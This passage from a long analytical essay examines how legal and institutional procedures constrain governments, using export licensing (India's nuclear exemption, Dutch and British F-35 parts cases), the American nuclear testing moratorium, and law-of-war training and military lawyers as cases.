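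The buyer then signs an undertaking that states the final user and the purpose, and officials check both against intelligence and earlier refusals. This is probably the weakest step, since a buyer can lie. In 2012 American agents arrested Qiang Hu, a sales manager at the Shanghai subsidiary of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company that makes pressure sensors. Hu and others had obtained American licences in the names of false buyers and passed thousands of sensors to customers the US government had never approved.

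In Britain, three departments review an export licence application. The business department issues the licence, the Foreign Office advises on the buyer's country, and the Ministry of Defence advises on what the goods can do. They work from eight published criteria. The High Court judgment *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025) quotes the first, which lists Britain's commitments, including United Nations sanctions, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the landmine ban, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on sales of conventional weapons. Officials have to consider whether a sale is consistent with these commitments even if they have never read the treaties.

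The government then grants the licence, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it and gives reasons. If it refuses a sale of listed nuclear-related goods, it notifies the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Those members are supposed to consult the refusing government before approving essentially the same sale, so that a German or Japanese competitor doesn't fill the order.

British law makes it a crime to export military goods without a licence, so they can't leave the country until the government approves. Much of the restraint comes from this default. If departments disagree or take months to decide, the goods stay in the country. A minister who wants a doubtful sale has to approve it, which leaves a record. If companies could export freely until the government objected, officials with doubts would have to win their argument before the goods left. Governments now use a similar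 licensing process for sales of advanced AI chips.

General or open licences are an important exception to the default. Governments issue them for regular trade between allies, and they cover any number of shipments to approved destinations, sometimes for years. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but it also means that once a licence exists, goods keep moving until someone decides to stop them.

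### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires suppliers to insist on international inspection of the nuclear material and equipment they sell, but it doesn't clearly require inspection of anything else. A country outside the treaty could therefore run an imported reactor under inspection and build its own reactor without inspection.

Congress closed this gap for American exports with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed in March 1978. A country that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear weapon state now had to accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, a condition known as full-scope safeguards, before it could buy American reactors or fuel. The condition also applied to existing customers after a grace period of about two years.

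India refused full-scope safeguards, but under a 1963 agreement the United States had promised to supply fuel for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the independent agency that licenses American nuclear exports, voted unanimously against two fuel shipments. Carter overruled it because he did not want a quarrel with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the previous December. The act let Congress block him if both houses objected. The House of Representatives objected by 298 votes to 98, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46, and fuel went to India.

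The first serious test of the act ended in an exception, which survived by only two votes. The Reagan administration avoided a repeat by agreeing with India in 1982 that France would supply the fuel instead, which left American law intact and kept the Tarapur reactors running.

A national licensing law has little effect on a buyer who can go to another supplier. Buyers had fewer alternatives after 1992, when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Congress had imposed this condition on American exports fourteen years earlier, and now nearly all the main exporters had adopted it. Compliance was imperfect. Russia sold fuel for Tarapur in 2001 under an exception for safety emergencies, over the objections of almost every other member.

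None of this kept India from building nuclear weapons. It made the plutonium in reactors that no foreign inspector could enter, and it tested five devices in May 1998. But the restrictions hurt its nuclear power programme. India has little high-grade uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity for lack of fuel. This gave Indian leaders a practical reason to want the rule changed, and American leaders something to bargain with.

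### What it took to exempt India

President George W. Bush wanted India as a strategic partner, partly as a counterweight to China. On 18 July 2005 he and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Bush could deliver his side of the deal only if Congress changed the law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed its guidelines.

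In March 2006 India agreed to place 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under inspection by 2014. Six of the 14 were already under inspection or due to be. India kept the remaining eight of the 22, along with its experimental breeder reactors, outside inspection and available for military use.

The administration then asked Congress for a bill under which the cooperation agreement would take effect unless Congress voted to stop it. Congress refused. The Hyde Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, let him waive the inspection requirement for India only after he certified that seven conditions were met, including that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had agreed by consensus. Both houses then had to approve the finished agreement. The act covered only India's past conduct, and the president's power to waive the rule would end if India tested another device.

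These conditions almost ended the deal in India. The communist parties that kept Singh in office saw the Hyde Act as American interference in Indian foreign policy, and they withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh's government won a confidence vote by 275 to 256. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections, approved India's inspection agreement on 1 August.

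The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 45 members at the time, and any of them could block the waiver. A first meeting in August 2008 failed. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted tighter terms, including an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way on 6 September, after heavy American lobbying and a public statement by India's foreign minister repeating the test moratorium. The waiver provides for consultation after a test but does not automatically end trade. The House approved the American agreement three weeks later by 298 to 117, and the Senate did so on 1 October by 86 to 13.

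Although the idea was popular in Washington, the process took a little over three years and required two acts of Congress, approval by the agency's board, and the consent of 44 other governments. The statute and the guidelines secured some real concessions from India: eight more reactors under inspection, a more formal promise not to test, and stricter export controls. But India kept its weapons and its uninspected reactors, so the demands of the 1978 act were not met. Critics also pointed out that importing uranium for power stations would free India's domestic uranium for bombs.

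The exemption also weakened the rule for others. China agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards either, and argued that an older contract covered them. The deal was supposed to bring American companies large orders, but they gained little. In 2010 India passed a law that exposed reactor suppliers to claims after an accident, and fifteen years later no American company had started building a reactor there.

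Three years is a long delay, but India's exemption had the support of large majorities in Congress and a determined president. The licensing law determined how hard the exemption was to get and how many people had to agree to it. No wording seems likely to have stopped a coalition that large, because it could have repealed the act.

### A permanent licence for F-35 parts

The Dutch government wanted to keep exporting F-35 parts and did not need to change the law to do so. The United States and its partners jointly produce the F-35, a combat aircraft, and Israel is a customer. The Netherlands hosts one of three international hubs that store parts for F-35 users, as NJB's *Dutch storage and supply of F-35 fighter jet parts* explains. In 2016 the Dutch trade minister granted a permanent licence for these exports, with Israel among the permitted destinations, and from then on the government did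 not have to approve individual shipments.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's campaign in Gaza, the government reviewed the licence. Ministers later said in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), the arms export file of the Dutch lower house, that they had asked whether general foreign policy and security considerations stood in the way of deliveries to Israel, and had concluded that they did not. They should have asked whether international obligations forbade the exports, because Dutch regulations rule out a licence where they do. The Arms Trade Treaty and the European Union's common rules on arms exports both forbid exports in certain cases. Under the European rules, a government must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods in serious violations of the laws of war.

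Three Dutch organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, took the state to court and lost at first. On 12 February 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that the clear risk existed and ordered the government to stop all exports of F-35 parts to Israel. The government appealed, but complied that month by changing the licence to exclude Israel.

Officials looked for ways around the order. *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024), a March article on the Dutch opinion site Joop, relayed a report by the public broadcaster NOS that the defence ministry had asked for diplomats to think about how deliveries could continue from other countries. NOS had seen confidential documents. The appeal court had also left one route open. Ministers told the Tweede Kamer in 2024 that they could in principle issue a new licence, with conditions on how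 Israel used the parts, if Israel were at war with other states or armed groups in the region. There is no sign that they issued one.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) ruled on the government's appeal on 3 October 2025. It held that judges must leave the assessment of risk to the minister, so the appeal court should not have made its own. But it also held that a minister who reassesses a licence must apply the treaty criteria, and may no longer allow the exports if he finds a clear risk. The 2023 review had not applied that test, so the court gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence using it. Israel stayed excluded from the licence in the meantime.

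In a letter, ministers welcomed the ruling as confirmation that foreign policy belongs to the government, but acknowledged that broader foreign policy interests could not count in the reassessment. They also complained that the case might make the Netherlands seem a less reliable partner in joint weapons projects.

On 13 November, the day before the deadline, the government completed the new assessment. A ceasefire had begun in Gaza on 10 October, but ministers told the Tweede Kamer that one month was too short to judge whether it would last, and kept Israel excluded. They promised another review within six months. That review, in mid-May 2026, had the same result, and the next is due within a further six months, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026).

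### Parts that reach Israel another way

In *Crucial victory*, its statement on the November decision, PAX wrote that no Dutch F-35 parts had gone directly to Israel since the appeal court's order. Parts could still reach Israel indirectly, because Dutch companies can send them to the United States or Italy, where manufacturers build them into aircraft that Israel may buy. A lower court confirmed in July 2024 that exports for the wider F-35 programme could continue.

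The government explained its reasoning in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Teunissen* (2025), its answers to an opposition member of parliament. When a part leaves the Netherlands, it may not yet be known which air force will end up with it, and the finished aircraft may be delivered years later. In such cases, if the country receiving the part is an ally, Dutch officials assess that country instead of the eventual user. This is an ordinary rule for joint projects and predates the war in Gaza. It also means that the end-user check fails for products that several countries make together.

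Parliament could not check the assessment either. The same member asked to see it, criterion by criterion, and ministers refused because it contained information that could damage relations with other countries.

Still, the case may have had effects beyond F-35 parts. The Dutch government withdrew some licences for components for naval ships after a reassessment found a growing risk that Israel would use the ships against Gaza. From April 2025 it also required individual review, the ordinary default, for some exports to Israel that companies had been making under general licences. The litigation probably contributed to both decisions, as did the course of the war and the political pressure it created in the Netherlands.

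### Al-Haq and the British exception

Britain makes more F-35 components than any country except the United States, and is the only source of some of them. In December 2023 Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, sued the British government for continuing to license arms to Israel. On 2 September 2024, while the case was pending, a new government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war in Gaza and that there was a clear risk of serious violations.

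The British criteria contain almost the same test as the Dutch ones, barring a licence if there is a clear risk. Ministers had now said publicly that the risk existed, but they still exempted F-35 components unless a company could tell that a particular part was going to Israel. The defence secretary had advised that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting supplies to every F-35 user, and that doing so would damage American confidence in Britain and NATO. The government relied legally on a sentence in its 2021 statement of the criteria that allowed ministers to announce "specific measures" for specific cases to Parliament. The business secretary announced the F-35 exemption the same day.

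Al-Haq argued that the exemption broke the Arms Trade Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and the Genocide Convention, as well as British law. In June 2025 Males and Steyn refused permission to bring the claim. Johnson (2025), in *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, quotes their view that such a sensitive and political issue was "a matter for the executive". Al-Haq tried again in the Court of Appeal, in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), and lost on 12 November, the day before the Dutch government finished its reassessment. The judges held that several of Al-Haq's arguments could not succeed because the minister had never claimed to apply the criteria to the F-35 parts and had openly set them aside.

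The different results come largely from how each country wrote the commitment into its law. The British act of 2002 requires ministers to publish licensing guidance and officials to "have regard" to it. Ministers can depart from the guidance if they have a good reason. The Dutch regulations make the international criteria binding, so a minister who finds a clear risk has no power to make an exception. Dutch judges are also used to applying treaties directly.

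The two policies were similar in practice. Both countries stopped exporting parts that they knew were going to Israel but kept supplying the international programme from which Israel draws. The Dutch organisations won a more valuable court order mainly because the Netherlands had a warehouse that shipped parts directly to Israel.

### How much an exception costs

PAX called the Dutch outcome "proof that the rule of law can intervene where political will fails". The case partly supports this claim, because private organisations with no diplomatic standing used a licensing rule to stop a trade that their government was defending, and the government complied while it appealed. The best evidence comes from the first year or so after the February 2024 ruling. By October 2025 ministers were saying that exports were unlikely to resume in the circumstances anyway, so the later decisions are weaker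 evidence of whether the rule could hold against their wishes.

A licensing rule is about as strong as the procedure for making an exception to it. Bush cared enough about India, and the British government about the F-35, to get an exception. Britain's took a few weeks of advice and a statement to Parliament. India's took more than three years, because Congress had put the condition in a statute and the Nuclear Suppliers Group could act only by consensus. A minister who can make an exception alone will probably do so when an important ally is involved.

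The Dutch ruling leaves a further weakness, because the Supreme Court held that a minister may reassess an existing licence when circumstances change but has no duty to do so. The government lost partly because it had chosen to reassess the licence in 2023, so a more cautious minister might decide it is safer not to. *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, a Dutch law article, notes that the ruling raises the question of whether open-ended licences in joint defence projects are legally valid. If the 2016 licence had expired every year or two, the minister would have had to apply the treaty criteria to renew it, and the parts would have stayed in the warehouse until he did.

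## The American halt to nuclear testing

Inertia has helped sustain the American halt to nuclear testing, whereas in the Dutch case it let companies go on shipping F-35 parts to Israel, because nobody had to renew their licence. The United States last exploded a nuclear device on 23 September 1992, in Nevada. The statute that banned further tests stopped applying in 1998, and the treaty that would have replaced it never entered into force. The United States has not tested again, although President Trump announced in October 2025 that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to start.

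### India met the condition in 1998

Congress passed the ban in autumn 1992 as an amendment to an energy spending bill. It stopped all tests for nine months, then allowed a few, mainly for safety, and banned all testing after September 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected to the amendment but signed the bill, which also contained money for a giant particle collider in his home state of Texas.

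The operative clause, as it long stood in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provides that "no underground test of nuclear weapons may be conducted by the United States" after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted".

The ban lapsed when India tested on 11 May 1998, a little over 19 months after it took effect. Pakistan tested later that month, and North Korea has since tested six times. Nothing in the clause revives the ban once another country has tested.

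By 1998 President Clinton was relying on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear explosions that he had signed in September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), 48 senators voted for it and 51 against, short of the 67 votes it needed. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

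A country that has signed a treaty must normally avoid defeating its purpose, unless it has made clear it will not join. The American position on this has weakened. In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the test-ban treaty, and explained that it was not currently pursuing ratification. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) records that the United States had never voted against the resolution before.

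Two older treaties do bind the United States. The 1963 treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the 1974 treaty limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A president who wants an underground test below that limit does not have to ask Congress to repeal a ban.

After Trump's announcement, members of Congress introduced bills to block a return to testing. But the defence act of 18 December 2025 re-enacted the 1992 clause word for word as 10 U.S.C. 6121, *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2025). The act moved many nuclear weapons laws to a different part of the code. The clause still counts from September 1996 and has the same exception, so on a plain reading, the ban had already been lifted when Congress re-enacted it.

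### What the laboratories do instead

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, had resisted test bans for decades. Tests had shown their designers whether weapons worked, and some had revealed failures. Clinton needed the laboratories' support, because senators would ask their directors whether the country could manage without testing.

Clinton issued a directive in 1993 to replace testing with science-based stockpile stewardship, a programme to keep existing warheads reliable without exploding any. When he committed to a complete test ban in August 1995, he attached conditions that included funding for stewardship, modern laboratories and the ability to resume tests. He also said he was prepared to leave the treaty if his officials could no longer vouch for a type of weapon essential to the nuclear deterrent.

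Under the programme, technicians take a sample of warheads apart each year and look for signs of age. If a part has deteriorated, they can replace it. It is difficult to tell whether a small change in an old part, or a small difference in a new one, would affect the explosion, so scientists combine new experiments with the records of more than a thousand old tests to find out.

Some of these experiments use plutonium. In a weapon, chemical explosives compress the plutonium until it sustains a growing chain reaction. In a "subcritical" experiment, scientists shock plutonium in the same way but use too little for such a reaction, so there is no nuclear explosion. They carried out 34 of these experiments under the Nevada desert between 1992 and May 2024. In other experiments, lasers at Livermore heat and compress a tiny fuel capsule to temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding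 weapon. Supercomputers simulate the whole explosion, and scientists check the simulations against data from the old tests.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, has asked Congress for $4.6 billion for weapons research and engineering in 2027. *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), by the agency's head, lists $910 million for computing, $914 million for laser fusion and $1.5 billion for assessment science, which includes two new underground sites for subcritical experiments. None of this money depends on a nuclear test. A scientist who joined Los Alamos at 25 in the month of the last test is now 59, so most of the people doing this work have probably never taken part in a test.

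The laboratories took time to trust the programme. In October 1999 their directors told senators that stewardship was promising but that they could not guarantee it would work, which helped the treaty's opponents. The directors now report every year that it works. Better computers and lasers explain part of this change, and another reason is probably that stewardship had become the laboratories' main scientific work.

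### A yearly answer about testing

Since 1996, senior officials have had to say each year whether the weapons are still safe and reliable without a test. Congress wrote this procedure into law in 2002. The three laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command, the military headquarters responsible for using the weapons, send their assessments to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defence. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, they must also consider whether a nuclear test would help resolve any problem they have found.

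After Trump's announcement, former energy secretary Moniz pointed out in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks* that every year the answer has been that no nuclear test is needed. The procedure doesn't forbid testing, but a president who claims that the weapons need it has to contradict the written judgement of the people who built them and of the officer who would have to use them.

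There is some reason to discount the laboratories' assurances. The assessments are classified, and a director who reported that stewardship was failing would be admitting that the laboratory had failed at a very expensive task. The head of Strategic Command has less reason to protect the laboratories' budgets and would suffer more if a warhead didn't work, so that officer's agreement is stronger evidence.

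### Two to three years to prepare

The United States keeps the ability to resume nuclear testing, but slowly. Since 1993, its policy has been to stay ready to test within 24 to 36 months of a president's decision. *As STRATCOM nominee testifies, Trump said start testing nukes* (Salem, 2025) reports that a simple test would take six to ten months. The two kinds of test differ mostly in what scientists would learn from them. One official told CNN that the government could "make the ground shake" sooner, but only as a political signal.

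A 2012 National Academies of Sciences study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that environmental, health and safety rules would take up more of the time needed to resume testing than the technical work. Opponents could also sue. A president could shorten the process by declaring a national emergency and waiving the rules, but that would draw more attention to the decision.

Test readiness also no longer has its own budget line. The NNSA has had no programme specifically for it since 2010 and relies on subcritical experiments to keep its staff in practice. In January 2013 Congress repealed a provision that had funded maintaining the ability to test underground.

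Because a test takes so long to prepare, a president has to decide early in a term. If the NNSA had started work on the day of Trump's announcement, a full test would have been ready between the end of October 2027 and the end of October 2028, and his term ends in January 2029. Officials who wanted to avoid a test would not have to refuse an order, because the ordinary procedures would take up most of the time available.

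### "On an equal basis"

The first Trump administration discussed a test in 2020, partly to put pressure on Russia and China in arms talks, but did not carry one out. On 30 October 2025, Korean time, shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping in South Korea, Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. He said the process would begin immediately. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion.

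Trump named the wrong department in his announcement, since the NNSA would carry out a nuclear test. He also did not specify whether he meant testing missiles, warheads or both.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted the mildest reading of the order within days. "These are not nuclear explosions," he told Fox News on 2 November, according to the American Institute of Physics. He described "system tests" of all the other parts of a weapon and said his department was already working on them. On this reading, the president had ordered the NNSA to keep doing what it was already doing. Like the treaty opponents whom Chayes and Chayes describe, officials who disliked the order could argue over its wording instead of defying it.

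Some officials also opposed testing in private. CNN's *Department of Energy officials to meet with White House* (2025) reported that Wright, Brandon Williams and laboratory officials were planning to talk the White House out of explosive tests. NNSA staff had written Wright and Williams a memo listing everything the agency already does to check its weapons and how long a return to testing would take. According to CNN's sources, the agency had not expected the order, had received no explanation of it and was not planning a test. An Energy Department spokesman denied that officials were trying to dissuade the president, and the White House said it had ruled nothing out. Kimball (2025) wrote in *Trump’s Nuclear Test Rhetoric and Reality* that by December the department had privately told the White House that explosive tests were unnecessary and would be counterproductive. Kimball heads the Arms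 Control Association, which campaigns against testing.

In February 2026 the State Department offered a stronger reason to test. Thomas DiNanno, its senior arms control official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the shock to hide it. China called this a lie. The organisation that monitors the test ban had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but could not tell what had caused them. Its network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A colleague of DiNanno's estimated the alleged test at around ten tons, or more if China had muffled it.

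Officials still disagreed in March. DiNanno told a Senate committee that the administration was working out how to implement Trump's order, and he did not rule out full underground tests. According to Navy Times, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told another committee two days later that he supported the latest finding that nuclear weapons were reliable without such tests.

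By May the energy officials were less willing to rule out testing. At his confirmation hearing in 2025, Williams had said he would not advise it. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 13 May, he called testing a "multidimensional problem" and said its geopolitical side was for the president to decide. Wright said that explosive tests were not needed to make sure the weapons worked, but that "there may be other reasons" for a president to want one. The annual certification cannot counter those other reasons, because it covers only the condition of the weapons.

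The accusation against China has meanwhile given the NNSA the task of learning how to detect muffled nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel for this purpose (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment*). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, wrote that the administration was pushing for American and Chinese visits to each other's nuclear sites. In remarks on 9 October, Kimball still treated Trump's threat as unresolved (Arms Control Association 2026, *The CTBT at 30*). Nearly a year after Trump's announcement, the United States had still not set off a nuclear explosion.

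This is moderately good evidence that the institution matters. Officials had a programme, a certificate that it worked and a long timetable for the alternative, and they cited all three. But it isn't clear that Trump wanted a nuclear explosion. One White House official told CNN that Trump was being "purposefully vague", and another thought he meant missiles. No public document shows him ordering the NNSA to prepare an explosive test, so we don't know whether the agency could have resisted such an order, or for how long.

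### Stewardship and new weapons

A change in the NNSA's work could weaken the halt more than another announcement would. Stewardship maintains old designs that have already been tested successfully. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that the NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. The agency has asked for $499 million to develop new ones quickly and wants to demonstrate novel systems within two years.

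The more a new design differs from the tested ones, the less useful the old test data are. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts expect new warheads to lead to demands for explosive tests. If a laboratory director reported that a new warhead needed such a test, the yearly certification would become an argument for testing. Computers and laser experiments may be good enough to prevent this, and Williams credits stewardship with giving the agency the computing power to design weapons faster. Still, the programme was a bargain in which the laboratories gave up testing and the government did not ask them for radically new weapons, and the government is now changing its side of it.

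### Does the United States simply gain from a freeze?

The simplest rival explanation is that the halt suits the United States. It has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests by the Hoover Institution's count, against 715 for Russia and 45 for China. If everybody stops, the country with the most data keeps its lead. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, warned in November 2025 that a return to testing would let Russia and China catch up.

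The technical evidence mostly supports him. In 2012 the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, concluded that tests with extremely small nuclear yields would be of limited value to the United States, which has better tools, but could be of some use to Russia. Larger tests, of one to a hundred tons, would let the United States, Russia and China improve their computer models and develop low-yield weapons. They would probably need several tests of many kilotons to field strategic weapons outside their past experience. China has the most to learn from such a series.

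If this is the whole explanation, the halt resembles the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe. The certification and the laboratories' budgets would then result from a policy that presidents favoured anyway.

But America's advantage in data does not explain everything. It gives China a reason to resume testing, yet China has, at least in public, kept to its declared moratorium since 1996. If the American accusation is true, China took trouble to keep its test small and hidden, which suggests it expected open testing to have bad consequences. The advantage also does not explain Trump's announcement. He said he didn't want to lead the only country that doesn't test, so he either had not heard the argument about America's lead or did not accept it. Officials who did accept it had to present it to him.

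Institutional habit also explains only part of the halt. Stewardship barely existed when the halt began, and its own scientists doubted it in 1999. In those years the halt depended on Congress's conditional ban and then on Clinton's wish for a treaty. Habit can account only for the later period, after the Senate had rejected the treaty and the laboratories had reorganised their work around not testing.

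Two events could separate the two explanations, but neither has happened. The first is a serious fault in a warhead that the laboratories could not resolve with computers. If officials were only protecting a lead over China, they would weigh the fault against what China might learn, and might well recommend a test. If habit were stronger, they would look for ways to avoid testing, such as replacing the part, retiring the warhead or asking for a bigger laser. The second is an open series of large Chinese tests. The freeze would then no longer protect America's lead, so continued American restraint would be hard to explain by self-interest.

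We could learn something sooner from the records of the officials' talks with the White House in late 2025, if a later government releases them. CNN's sources gave both kinds of reason. They worried that China would use an American test as an excuse for its own, and they said the agency neither needed nor planned a test.

The two explanations overlap, because stewardship created part of the American interest in not testing. In 1992 the United States had the world's largest collection of test data but no proven way to maintain its weapons without more tests. Three decades of spending on computers, lasers and experiments turned that data into an advantage that new testing would put at risk.

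## Law-of-war training, military lawyers and the ban on torture

One agency and three laboratories handle American nuclear testing, whereas the laws of war have to govern more than a million American service members, many of them under 25 and often far from any judge or inspector. The core of those laws is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Governments rely mainly on training and military lawyers to get soldiers to follow these laws.

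### How the Geneva Conventions reach a soldier

The conventions require member states to include the study of the conventions in "programmes of military and, if possible, civil instruction" (quoted by Hoffman). The duty is also customary law, as Rossi notes in *Training Armed Forces in International Humanitarian Law*, so it binds states regardless of what they have signed. But each state decides how to do the teaching. *Towards effective military training in international humanitarian law* (2015) traces this gap to an old assumption that spreading knowledge of the law would be enough to prevent violations.

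The American system grew out of the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers in Vietnam. An Army inquiry found, among other things, that the soldiers had been poorly trained in the law of war. In 1974 the Defense Department issued a directive that required the services to teach the subject and report violations.

Lawyers first turn the treaties into a manual. The Army's 1956 manual on land warfare stayed in use until 2019, but probably few privates read it. Recruits learn a short list of rules instead: fight only combatants, don't harm anyone who surrenders, care for the wounded, don't torture, report violations. Before a mission the commander issues rules of engagement, which are orders about when soldiers may fire, and soldiers often carry a summary on a pocket card. These rules are usually stricter than the treaties, because commanders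 also worry about allies and local opinion. In exercises, instructors stage a surrender or a gunman in a crowd, and the troops have to decide what to do.

Commanders also have uniformed lawyers, called judge advocates or JAGs. For a planned air strike, intelligence officers identify a building, and planners choose a bomb and estimate how many civilians it could kill. The judge advocate then considers whether the building is a lawful target, whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain, and whether a different weapon or hour would spare more people. The commander makes the decision after hearing the lawyer's advice. In a sudden firefight, soldiers have no time to consult a lawyer, so they have to rely on the rules of engagement and what they remember from training.

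### Andrew Bell's cadets, veterans and guerrillas

It is hard to measure whether training changes conduct, because armies don't assign it at random and researchers rarely see combat. The political scientist Andrew Bell has probably done the most to measure it. His *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (2024) compares three ways of becoming a US Army officer. (IHL is international humanitarian law, or the laws of war.) The military academy at West Point takes four years and includes the most hours of IHL training. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts three months.

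Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees, some at the start of their training and others at the end. One question was whether they would risk members of their own unit to limit civilian deaths. New trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. Trainees finishing the two lighter programmes gave much the same answers, but West Point cadets at the end of their training ranked civilians above their own unit. Growing older doesn't explain the change in the cadets' answers, because civilian students showed no such change over their years at university. The lighter programmes did shift opinion when the choice was between civilians and a military objective. Persuading future officers to accept risks to their own soldiers seems to take much more training.

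These are stated attitudes, and selection could account for some of the difference. Bell compared new trainees with a different group who were finishing, so if cadets with harsher views dropped out, the average would improve even if no one had learned anything. West Point also chooses whom to admit. Politics may matter too. For *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed ROTC cadets in 12 battalions and found a partisan gap in their views on protecting civilians.

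To get closer to behaviour, Bell asked Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about their units. They reported that West Point graduates enforced the laws of war more than other officers did, but did not enforce military rules in general any more than others. Units whose leaders stressed ethics also gave much higher priority to protecting civilians, even after Bell accounted for enemy threat, discipline and morale. But the same veterans described both the leader and the unit, so someone who admired his lieutenant may remember both favourably. Two of the comparisons between West Point graduates and other officers were also not statistically significant.

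Bell's 2016 article in *Security Studies* examines how combatants behaved in the Ugandan civil wars. In the early 1980s Yoweri Museveni's guerrillas, the National Resistance Army, had a written code of conduct and political classes, and executed soldiers for murdering civilians. The government army killed civilians in large numbers. Bell attributes much of the difference to military culture. The guerrillas also depended on villagers for food and shelter, which gave them a practical reason to behave well. After they took power in 1986 and fought in the hostile north and east, their conduct worsened. At Mukura in 1989 soldiers locked men in a railway wagon, where 69 of them suffocated. The army no longer depended on civilians as it had before, but it had also absorbed many former enemies, who may have diluted its culture, so either could explain the change.

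### What moves soldiers' opinions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, commissioned a larger study in the 2010s. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, 2018) reports on Bell's research with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army. In one experiment, Australian soldiers advised a commander whether to strike a bomb-maker in a residential area, knowing that civilians would probably die. Some versions of the question added that the unit's lawyer considered the strike illegal, some that most of the unit thought it unethical, and some included both warnings. Officers responded more than enlisted soldiers to each warning, and most strongly to the two together.

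This kind of experiment largely avoids the selection problem, because the researchers control who reads which version, but it still measures opinions about an imaginary strike. Another experiment varied the share of comrades who opposed an operation. The share mattered, but its effect tapered off above 50 percent, so trainers may not need to convince a whole unit.

Soldiers in both armies also worried far more about punishment under domestic and military law than under "IHL". This is some of the best direct evidence for putting treaty rules into national law, since soldiers respond to the courts that can try them. Soldiers in both armies gave military lawyers low ratings as instructors because they saw them as generalists without combat experience.

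Australia's Royal Military College tested its cadets' conduct instead of their opinions. During a week-long exercise, instructors deprived cadets of food and sleep, then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many went along and were shocked when they later heard the recordings. The college built a new ethics course around the exercise.

Two years after the Red Cross study, an official inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Some patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill. These men had received law-of-war training. Terry and McQuinn had noted that special forces soldiers form especially strong bonds with their comrades, and that such loyalty can keep witnesses quiet.

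For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), the American law professor Laura Dickinson interviewed more than twenty US judge advocates who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. They described commanders who included them in planning and took their advice. Dickinson concluded that such lawyers have most influence when they work alongside the troops, believe in the rules, answer to an independent legal hierarchy and can help bring about rewards or punishments. Her evidence consists of the lawyers' own accounts of their influence, and lawyers whom commanders ignored may have been less eager to talk. The conditions she identified are still useful for judging what later happened to the American system.

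### Submarines in 1939

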